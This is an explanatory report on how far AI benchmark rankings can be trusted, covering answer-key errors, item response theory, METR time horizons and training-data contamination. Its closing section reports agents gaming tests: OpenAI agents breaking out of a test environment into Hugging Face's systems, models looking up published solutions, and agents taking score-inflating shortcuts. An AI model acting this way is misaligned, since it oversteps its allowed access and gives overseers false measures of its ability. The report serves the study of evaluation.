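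*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemistry and biology tests of AI models, lists the details to report when comparing a model with people: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the test conditions, and any differences from the model's test. The same list is useful for checking any claim that a model is "superhuman".

### What beating the baseline shows

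A benchmark can still measure progress after a model beats the human baseline, because that baseline can be far below the score at which the benchmark saturates. On ImageNet, the winning system had passed a trained person's accuracy by 2015, but the winners' error rate kept falling until 2017.

A model can score higher on a test than everyone who takes it and still be worse than the best person in each subject. Suppose a test covers ten subjects equally, and ten specialists take it, each scoring 95% in their own subject and 40% in the other nine. Each specialist scores 45.5% overall. A model that scores 80% in every subject finishes 34.5 points ahead of each of them overall, but it is 15 points behind the relevant specialist in every subject, so the specialist is still the better choice for someone with a problem in that subject.

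### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in the answer key matter little while models fail most of the items anyway. Near the top of the scale they can decide the ranking. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys. A model that answers every question correctly gets no credit for those 30 and scores 97%. To score higher, a model has to give some of the wrong answers in the key:

| | Perfect model | Flawed model |
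|---|---|---|
| Points on the 970 sound items | 970 | 960 |
| Points on the 30 items with wrong keys | 0 | 20 |
| Benchmark score | 97% | 98% |
| Answers that are actually right | 100% | at most 97% |

The flawed model ranks first because it reproduced 20 of the key's errors. It may have learned the key during training, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to look for test answers in the training data.

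Wrong answer keys do less harm to a ranking when every model loses the same points to them. In the earlier example of a paired test, two models scored 95% and 93% on 1,000 items and missed 30 of the same items. If all 30 had wrong keys, a model that answered every item correctly would score 97%. The leader would be only 2 points below that, but its lead of 20 items over the other model would not change.

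Audits have found high error rates in benchmarks that people still use. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken, and Epoch AI had to correct or remove 40% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 when it revised the benchmark. If all of those faulty problems had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on that version, which was too low to reveal such a limit.

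A benchmark's error rate doesn't translate directly into a ceiling on scores, because some faulty items are too lenient. A coding task with weak tests accepts code that doesn't work. Each faulty item therefore has to be checked to see whether it rejects good answers or accepts bad ones. A quick way to start is to have an expert review only the items on which several strong models from different developers give the same answer and it differs from the key. This will probably find many of the wrong keys, but will miss any error that the models share with the key.

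### When the marker knows less than the model

Essays, research plans and long proofs have no simple answer key, so someone has to judge them. A marker who can't follow a sound argument may mark it as wrong. Suppose two models produce sound arguments 90% and 99% of the time, and the marker can follow 80% of the sound ones and rejects everything else. The models score 72% and 79%, which understates both but keeps them in the right order. If the better model's arguments are harder to follow and the marker accepts only 70% of its sound ones, it scores 69% and ranks below the weaker model.

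Scores above the human range are also hard to interpret. A reader can make sense of a 65% on the chemistry test by knowing that graduates working from memory get the same score. But if no group of people scores above 95%, human results don't help a reader judge whether the gap between models scoring 96% and 99% reflects a small or large difference in ability.

### Putting models and items on one scale

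Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. In its simplest form, the probability P that a model solves an item depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The table shows what the formula predicts for models with abilities of 3 and 4.

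| Item difficulty | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 4 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 0.2 points |

The two models differ by the same amount in every row, but only the items of difficulty 4 show it clearly. A tester would need about 280 items of difficulty 0, but only about 32 of difficulty 4, to expect a gap of 1.96 standard errors between these models, by the standard-error formula for independent scores. Items of difficulty 10 are nearly useless because both models fail almost all of them.

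A benchmark for frontier models therefore needs items close to the models' own level. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that such items will become increasingly expensive because fewer and fewer experts can write them. Its mathematical model assumes that the cost of an item rises at an increasing rate with difficulty, so the paper shows the consequences of a shortage of experts without establishing how severe the shortage is.

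Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a program estimates them by searching for the values that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. The formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and an ability of 4 is not twice an ability of 2.

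### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to dozens of benchmarks at once, treating each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model gets a higher rating if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models score badly on it. The ECI estimates the ratings and difficulties together.

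This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. A third model has taken both and scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The simple formula then gives a comparison in three steps:

1. Set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0. The old model's 50% gives it an ability of 0, and the connecting model's 88% gives it an ability of 2.
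2. The connecting model's 27% on the hard benchmark means that this benchmark's difficulty is 1 above the model's ability, so it is 3.
3. The new model's 73% on the hard benchmark means that its ability is 1 above that difficulty, so it is 4.

The formula also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model 5% on the hard one. Testers could check both predictions.

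An error in one connecting score affects the estimated abilities of other models. If a poor test setup lowered the connecting model's score on the hard benchmark by 5 points, that benchmark would look harder, and the new model's estimated ability would rise by about 0.27 even though its own score was the same. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method and says that it still needs better ways to ensure that scores are comparable.

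The ECI's scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150. A model at 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that doesn't mean it is 7% more capable than GPT-5. Even the distances depend on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. To make the values more concrete, Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark.

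### Testing the assumption of a single ability

The ECI assumes that one number can summarise a model's ability. Suppose model X has an ability of 4 in mathematics and 2 in coding, while model Y has 2 in mathematics and 4 in coding. An index built from equal numbers of mathematics and coding benchmarks would place both near 3 and predict that each would score 50% on a mathematics benchmark of difficulty 3. But X would score 73% and Y 27%. Adding more coding benchmarks to the index would put Y ahead, although neither model had changed.

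Real scores also appear to reflect more than one ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* cites an Epoch AI analysis that found a second pattern in benchmark scores besides general capability and named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. A single ability fits even less well when people are placed on the same scale as models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty fits both. The essay therefore replaces the single ability with four. This is more realistic, but the four abilities may rank the models differently, and the user has to decide which matter.

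In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 18 scales to rate what a test item demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 (none) to 5 or more, which a language model used to rate 16,108 items. They object that the values item response theory produces depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included.

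In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because the item demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model reaches only 2. Comparing averages would give the opposite prediction, since the model averages 2.25 and the item 1.25. In tests on 15 language models, the demand ratings predicted success on individual items better than the methods Zhou and colleagues compared them with, especially on new kinds of task.

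A reader can check whether the single scale is good enough for a particular choice by comparing each candidate's actual scores on benchmarks for the relevant skill with the scores expected for its ECI value. If a model consistently scores higher than expected in coding, the general index understates its coding ability. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

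A high ECI value doesn't show that a model is good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI values, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR uses a unit that is easier to grasp, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people when they succeed.

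METR calculates it in five steps, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe for the 228 tasks METR used until this autumn:

1. Write self-contained tasks with clear instructions that a program can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. Time skilled people on each task, usually with about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
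3. Run the model on each task, normally six times, and check the runs for cheating and for budgets that were too small.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a version of the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. For a task that takes people t hours, it is

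ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where a and b are numbers fitted to the model's results. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.6, a model would solve 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 48 minutes. The shorter figure is more relevant to a user who can't easily tell when the model has failed.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

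METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so a model at 27 hours is about seven weeks of progress ahead of a model at 20 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

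Tasks that require judgement are harder for models, although Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on these too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The 27-hour figure therefore doesn't mean that models can take over every kind of work of that length.

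### How far to trust the human times

METR's testers generally give people and models the same instructions and tools, and ask the people to work as fast as they can. But unlike employees, these people don't already know the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its measured times probably overestimate how long a professional would take in their usual job.

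Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Leaving out failed attempts also biases the measured times. If only the quickest of four people finishes a task, the recorded length is that person's time, so the task looks shorter than it would be for most people.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to see how much this matters. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could become anything from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor also multiplies every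 model's horizon by that factor. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that might affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short compared with the short ones.

If all the models attempt the same tasks and the same slope b fits them all, the order of their horizons depends only on how many tasks each one solves, counting any weights the tester gives the tasks. Changing the human times would then change the gap in hours between two models but not which is ahead. Nguyen and Fithian found that the abilities from their own item-response model, rescaled but not converted into hours, almost exactly reproduced METR's plot.

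The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty for models between METR tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

### Uncertainty at long task lengths

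Time horizon estimates are least certain for the best models. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling rate, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR's task set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had to guess how long these take people more often than for shorter tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

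Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks remain unsolved. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Such a mistake can distort the comparison between models, whereas a constant error in the human times would not. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

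The harder tasks in the November report make longer horizons easier to measure. But people rarely have time to attempt tasks that take several days, so testers are likely to rely more on estimates as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the roughly linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time may not continue beyond the lengths already tested. For models, 100-hour tasks might be barely harder than 30-hour ones, or much harder.

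A paired comparison of the tasks each model solved may separate two models even when their intervals overlap. Without that comparison, a lead of 27 hours to 20 is too small to support a ranking.

### Unsolved problems as tests

Testers need neither human completion times nor answer keys if they use unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. FrontierMath Erdős does this with open conjectures and proofs written in Lean. No expert has to know the answer beforehand or follow the proof, so the test still works if the model is better at mathematics than the experts.

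Unlike yes-or-no conjectures, some open problems also allow partial progress. For example, a tester might ask a model for the largest set of points on a grid with no three in a straight line. A program can check any proposed set and count its points, so the tester can rank two models even if neither finds the largest set.

The main weakness is the small number of successes. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on FrontierMath Erdős, and its rivals solved none. These solutions are impressive mathematics but weak evidence for a ranking, because if two equally good models had two exclusive wins between them, the same model would have both half the time. At Astra's success rate of 3%, a tester would need about 200 conjectures to expect the six exclusive wins that establish a lead over a model that solves none. At the same budget of $300 per problem, that could cost about $61,000 for each model.

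Failures on unsolved problems are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how difficult a problem is until someone solves it. In terms of item response theory, the difficulty of most of these problems may be so far above every model's ability that they can't distinguish one model from another. Other problems may have stayed open mainly because few people tried them, so solving one doesn't prove that a model is better than the best mathematicians.

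A fair ranking needs every model to attempt the same problems with the same budget, and preferably at the same time, because later models may learn from published solutions. Solving a famous problem shows what one model can do, but not that it is better than models that never tried the problem. The proof checker verifies only the formal statement it receives, so if someone translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, a model can earn the point by proving something easier.

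## Checking whether test answers reached the model

Contamination is hard to prove because developers rarely publish their training data. Outsiders usually rely on indirect signs, and every known method misses some cases and raises false alarms in others. Which method can work depends on how the answers reached the model.

### How test material gets to a model

The simplest way for test answers to reach a model is through a copy of the benchmark file. Benchmark makers often put their questions and answers on a public website, and developers collect text from such sites in bulk. Answers also spread piecemeal. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, point to blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that reproduce a question along with its answer. These remain in the training data even if a developer deletes every copy of the benchmark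 file. Reddy and Karmakar add that some people deliberately train on test items to raise a score.

The answers in SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed, because its bug reports and repairs come from public software projects. Many model developers use these projects as training data. If a model's training data includes a version of Django released after a repair, it contains the repaired code and perhaps the release notes describing the repair.

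A question can also reach the model in different words or another language. Some of these versions are adapted from the benchmark, but others arise independently because people who write textbooks and courses often come up with the same standard exercises for their subject.

Test answers can also reach a model through fine-tuning. After the main training on web text, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen to teach a skill or style. Some of these sets are derived from benchmarks. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) note in *BAITBENCH* that such a set can contaminate a model without repeating any test item word for word. A leaked item can also affect the model more in fine-tuning than in web text, because the set is small and training may go over it several times.

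Finally, a model running as an agent, with tools and perhaps internet access, may find the answer during the test. Searching its training data would not reveal this, since the answer may not be there.

### Exact copies, rewordings and questions from the same source

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) distinguishes training on exact copies of test items, on reworded copies, and on other items from the same source, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. The last is really a form of training on the test task, since the model never sees the items it is scored on.

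Chai and colleagues measured all three on Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They fine-tuned one copy on general instructions mixed with some benchmark items, each appearing three times, and another copy on the same number of examples with no benchmark items. The inflation is the difference between the two copies' scores.

| Benchmark and kind of exposure | Clean copy | Exposed copy | Inflation, in points |
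|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exact copies | 45.1% | 89.2% | 44.1 |
| MMLU, rewordings | 43.4% | 87.5% | 44.1 |
| MMLU, other items from the same source | 40.6% | 47.5% | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA, exact copies | 28.7% | 97.6% | 68.9 |
| TruthfulQA, rewordings | 24.9% | 97.1% | 72.2 |
| TruthfulQA, other items from the same source | 26.9% | 86.1% | 59.2 |

Rewording the questions gave no protection. Other items from the same source helped models only a little on MMLU but a great deal on TruthfulQA, probably because MMLU covers 57 subjects with little in common, while TruthfulQA's questions are all about popular misconceptions. A model can learn from a few of them to avoid the popular answer.

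These figures are close to the worst case. The model was small, and it trained on the leaked items three times in a short fine-tuning run just before the test. An item that appears once among trillions of words of web text should have a much weaker effect.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. In practice, only the developer can do this, except for the few models whose full training data is public.

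A program cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, searches the training data for each run, and flags the question if it finds more than a set share of them. A 20-word question has 13 such runs. Changing the tenth word breaks eight of them and leaves five, or 38%, so a program with a 30% threshold still flags the question. But changing the seventh and fourteenth words breaks all 13, so the program misses the question, as it would if the question were translated.

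Text quoted in a question causes false alarms. A reading test may use a passage from Wikipedia, which almost every model was trained on, but that doesn't mean the training data included the question or its answer. Searching by meaning instead of wording catches more reworded copies, but it also returns many passages that merely share a topic with the question, so someone has to check the matches.

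Researchers who can't see a model's training data sometimes search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and entered the beginning of each into a search engine. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 66.7% in philosophy, but the philosophy figure is only six questions out of nine.

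Such a search shows what is online today, which is some guide to how exposed a benchmark is. It can't help rank models, because it gives the same result for all of them. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added 3 to 5.4 points to MMLU scores, depending on the subject area. They multiplied the average accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so the figures are assumptions about the effect of contamination, not measurements of it.

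### Looking for signs in the model's behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and text it has memorised gets an unusually high one. One test uses this to find benchmark files in the training data. A model that was not trained on a file is no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order of the questions than to any other order. The tester calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order, then does the same for 999 random shuffles of the questions. If the published order has a higher probability than all 999, the model was almost certainly trained on the file, since this would happen by chance only once in 1,000 tests. Oren and colleagues used this method to prove that test sets were in training data, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*.

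The tester needs the probabilities the model gives to a supplied text. Anyone can calculate them for a downloadable model, but many commercial services don't reveal them. The test gives a false alarm if the published order follows a pattern, such as easy questions before hard ones, that a model could give a higher probability without having been trained on the file. It misses items that appeared in the training data one at a time, in a different order or reworded. A positive result doesn't show how many points the contamination added to the model's score.

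A tester with no special access can show the model a multiple-choice question with the correct answer marked and one wrong option hidden, then ask it to write the hidden option. Wrong options are somewhat arbitrary, so reproducing one word for word suggests that the model has seen the question before. When Reddy and Karmakar tried this on their 513 questions, five of the six models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 13% to 21% of cases.

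But some hidden options are easy to guess, such as west when the visible ones are north, south and east. The tester should therefore run the same test on newly written questions of the same kind and count only the difference in results as evidence. Reddy and Karmakar did not include this control. They also blanked out a word in the question and flagged the question if a model filled in that word or reproduced at least half of the hidden option's wording. This flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, but the figure is weak evidence of memorisation because a good reader can often fill in a missing word too.

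Reddy and Karmakar's results for the sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, show how a faulty test setup can look like contamination. The model never reproduced a hidden option exactly, but its replies contained at least half of the option's wording 77% of the time. It also answered only 29% of ordinary four-option questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a distinctive form of memory, but a simpler explanation is that the scoring program handled the model's long replies badly, since a long reply is likely to contain half the words of almost any short option.

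The remaining method is to write new questions that test the same knowledge at the same difficulty and compare the scores. It works on any model, and it catches rewordings and translations as well as exact copies. But the new questions may be harder, so it is better to compare how far several models' scores drop. If one model loses 12 points on the new questions and the others lose 3, the extra 9 points need an explanation. With 200 old and 200 new questions and scores around 80%, the standard error of one model's drop is about 4 points, so small differences between drops could easily be due to chance.

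If the training data are public, a tester can make a similar comparison within one benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Contamination may not explain all of this difference, because the problems that appear most often in training data also tend to be elementary.

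### Planting test items on purpose

None of these methods measures what the model would have scored without the exposure. Wei and colleagues could measure this because they had pairs of models that were identical apart from planted test items. Each model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and had trained on 500 billion tokens. For one model in each pair, the researchers inserted items from five benchmarks into the training data a random number of times, from 1 to 256, and held some items back. The other model trained without any insertions, so its score shows what the exposed model would have scored.

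They then drew simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of which the exposed model had seen. The table shows the typical error in that model's MMLU score, in percentage points, before and after applying the correction that worked best overall.

| How the exposed items entered | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Once each, chosen at random | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 16 times each, chosen at random | 6.4 | 1.4 |
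| 64 or 256 times each, chosen at random | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| 64 or 256 times each, easy items only | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 64 or 256 times each, medium items only | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| 64 or 256 times each, hard items only | 29.2 | 15.4 |

Leaking 30% of the items inflated the score by 13.1 points, so accuracy on those items rose by about 44 points, which is also what Chai and colleagues found for exact copies. When only hard items leaked, the score rose by nearly the maximum of 30 points, because the model would otherwise have missed almost all of them. When only easy items leaked, the score hardly changed.

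The correction requires two estimates for each item: the chance that the model memorised it, and the chance that the model would have answered it correctly without memorising it. If these are 80% and 40%, a correct answer counts for 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 points instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues estimated the chance that a model had memorised an item from the probability the model assigned to its wording, concentrating on the least expected words. Memorised text contains hardly any of the improbable words that usually appear in new text. This detector perfectly separated heavily copied MMLU items from clean ones. When an item that appeared 16 times in the training data was paired with a clean item, the detector gave the repeated item the higher score 79% of the time. For items that appeared once, the figure was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

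The probability that corresponds to a raw detector score depends on the model. Wei and colleagues therefore propose that developers "spike" their training data by planting some test items a known number of times, which shows what memorised text looks like in that model. Ten planted items were enough to calibrate a simple version of the detector. Planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as test items, so developers would not need to give up part of every benchmark.

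The correction can also make a score less accurate. When only easy items had leaked, it turned a nearly correct score into one that was off by 11 points, and nobody outside the experiment would know which row of the table applied. It has only been tried on exact copies. It also requires developers to plant the items before training, and others can check the result only if developers publish those items.

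Simpler corrections also have problems. Giving suspected items less weight left an error of 22.3 points when hard items had leaked, because the rest of the test was then too easy. For comparison, Chai and colleagues tried a method that samples many answers and adjusts for signs of memorisation. It lowered the contaminated model's score on leaked MMLU items from 89.2% to 22.4%, far below the clean copy's 45.1%.

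### Whether contamination changes the order

Contamination inflates scores, but it changes the ranking only if some models gain more points than others. For example, suppose model A can solve 80% of a benchmark's items without having seen them in training, and model B can solve 76%. Both get 95% right on items they have seen, and whether a model has seen an item is unrelated to the item's difficulty.

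| Share of items seen in training | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has seen any | 80.0% | 76.0% | A by 4.0 |
| Both have seen 30% | 84.5% | 81.7% | A by 2.8 |
| A has seen 5%, B has seen 30% | 80.8% | 81.7% | B by about 1 |

If both models have seen the same 30% of the items, their order stays the same but the gap shrinks, because they differ only on the other 70%. This makes a real lead harder to distinguish from chance. Unequal exposure can reverse the order. In this example, B overtakes A once B has seen more than a quarter of the items.

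Some evidence suggests that a contaminated benchmark can still rank models correctly. The order of image models hardly changed on newly collected ImageNet pictures, though all those models had trained on the same data. For language models, Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. The paraphrased version changed the wording, while the indirect version described people and things without naming them. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

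| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% (1) | 69.8% (1) | 68.8% (1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% (2) | 63.5% (3) | 62.5% (2) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% (3) | 57.3% (4) | 61.5% (3) |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% (4) | 67.7% (2) | 59.4% (4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% (5) | 46.9% (5) | 49.0% (5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% (6) | 33.3% (6) | 26.0% (6) |

The models ranked in the same order on the original and indirect versions, even though the gap between first and fourth place fell from 24.5 points to 9.4. On the paraphrased version, GPT-4o rose from fourth to second. But GPT-4o had written the paraphrases and may do better on its own wording, and its 4.2-point lead over Llama could easily be due to chance on 100 questions. The experiment is too weak to settle the matter either way.

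Reddy and Karmakar also report that models scored lower and ranked differently on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to exclude contaminated material. Some changes in ranking would happen on any new test, because models with similar scores switch places by chance.

A reader who doesn't know how exposed each model was can still estimate how much extra exposure would explain a lead, by dividing the lead by the difference between the model's accuracy on seen and unseen items. In the example, this difference is 19 points for model B, so a 4-point lead over an equally good rival would require B to have seen about an additional 21% of the test. The benefit is much smaller if the model saw each item only once. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a single exposure raised accuracy on exposed items by at most 6 points. At that rate, a 4-point lead would require the model to have seen about an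 additional two thirds of the test. Larger models may remember more from a single exposure than theirs did. Even so, contamination is a much more plausible explanation for leads of one or two points than for leads of ten.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to repair the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, which made models look less capable than they were. Some of the original tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, and others had descriptions that left out what the tests required. Expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people judging each one independently, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects the work to the company's safety framework, in which the ability to complete software tasks without help is a key part of one risk level, so a test that understated this ability could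 have hidden a risk.

The benchmark quickly became a standard part of model announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one.

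They found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task asks for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests require a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One such task describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

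The 59.4% covers only the tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass them fairly and the other tasks were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these, from Django, requires a new setting called edit_only, which the bug report doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced a setting of that name in about version 4.1. The faulty tests therefore did not lower every model's score equally, because a model exposed to the project's history could pass them. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement over the previous six months. But exposure may not explain all 31 solutions, and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

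OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had been exposed to the tasks. GPT-5 questioned each model about each task over 15 rounds, adapting its approach to the replies. Because GPT-5 had the correct repair, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details that could only have come from training. Given part of a bug report, GPT-5.2 wrote out the repair, including the exact condition the repair added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair for Django's bug with usernames ending in a line break, including the line numbers.

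On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. It argued that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

There is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but how much each gained is unknown. OpenAI gave examples but did not say how many tasks each model could recall, and Ganhotra points out that it never published its verdicts on individual tasks. Nobody can therefore recalculate the ranking without the affected tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since contamination can make rivals, especially those with open models, look better than they are. However, OpenAI's case is more credible because it rests partly on the behaviour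 of its own model.

When OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it recommended, models recalled fewer details and none reproduced a complete repair. But the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and developers began to add warnings to their own results. Ganhotra cites a note in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement about evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and a note from Anthropic that its checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because so many of the tasks were faulty. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

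### Answers found during the test

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. A search of training data could not have revealed this additional problem.

In an extreme case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

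Estimates of how common such shortcuts are vary widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked the record of every run. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs, for instance by looking up a published solution. They passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Of the earlier audits of similar tests, one found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and another in 3.4% of successful runs.

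This affects rankings because the inflation was uneven. One model didn't cheat at all, while the scores of others were up to five times too high. If a model's 40% pass rate is five times too high, it solved only 8% of the tasks without cheating, and it should rank far below a model that solved 30% without cheating.

How often agents cheat also depends on how tempting the test makes cheating. Prasad and colleagues built three data-analysis tasks, each with an optional shortcut that raises the visible score but fails on hidden data. Overall, seven agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 took it most often, in 76.1% of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did record experiments, it took the shortcut 46.8% of the time.

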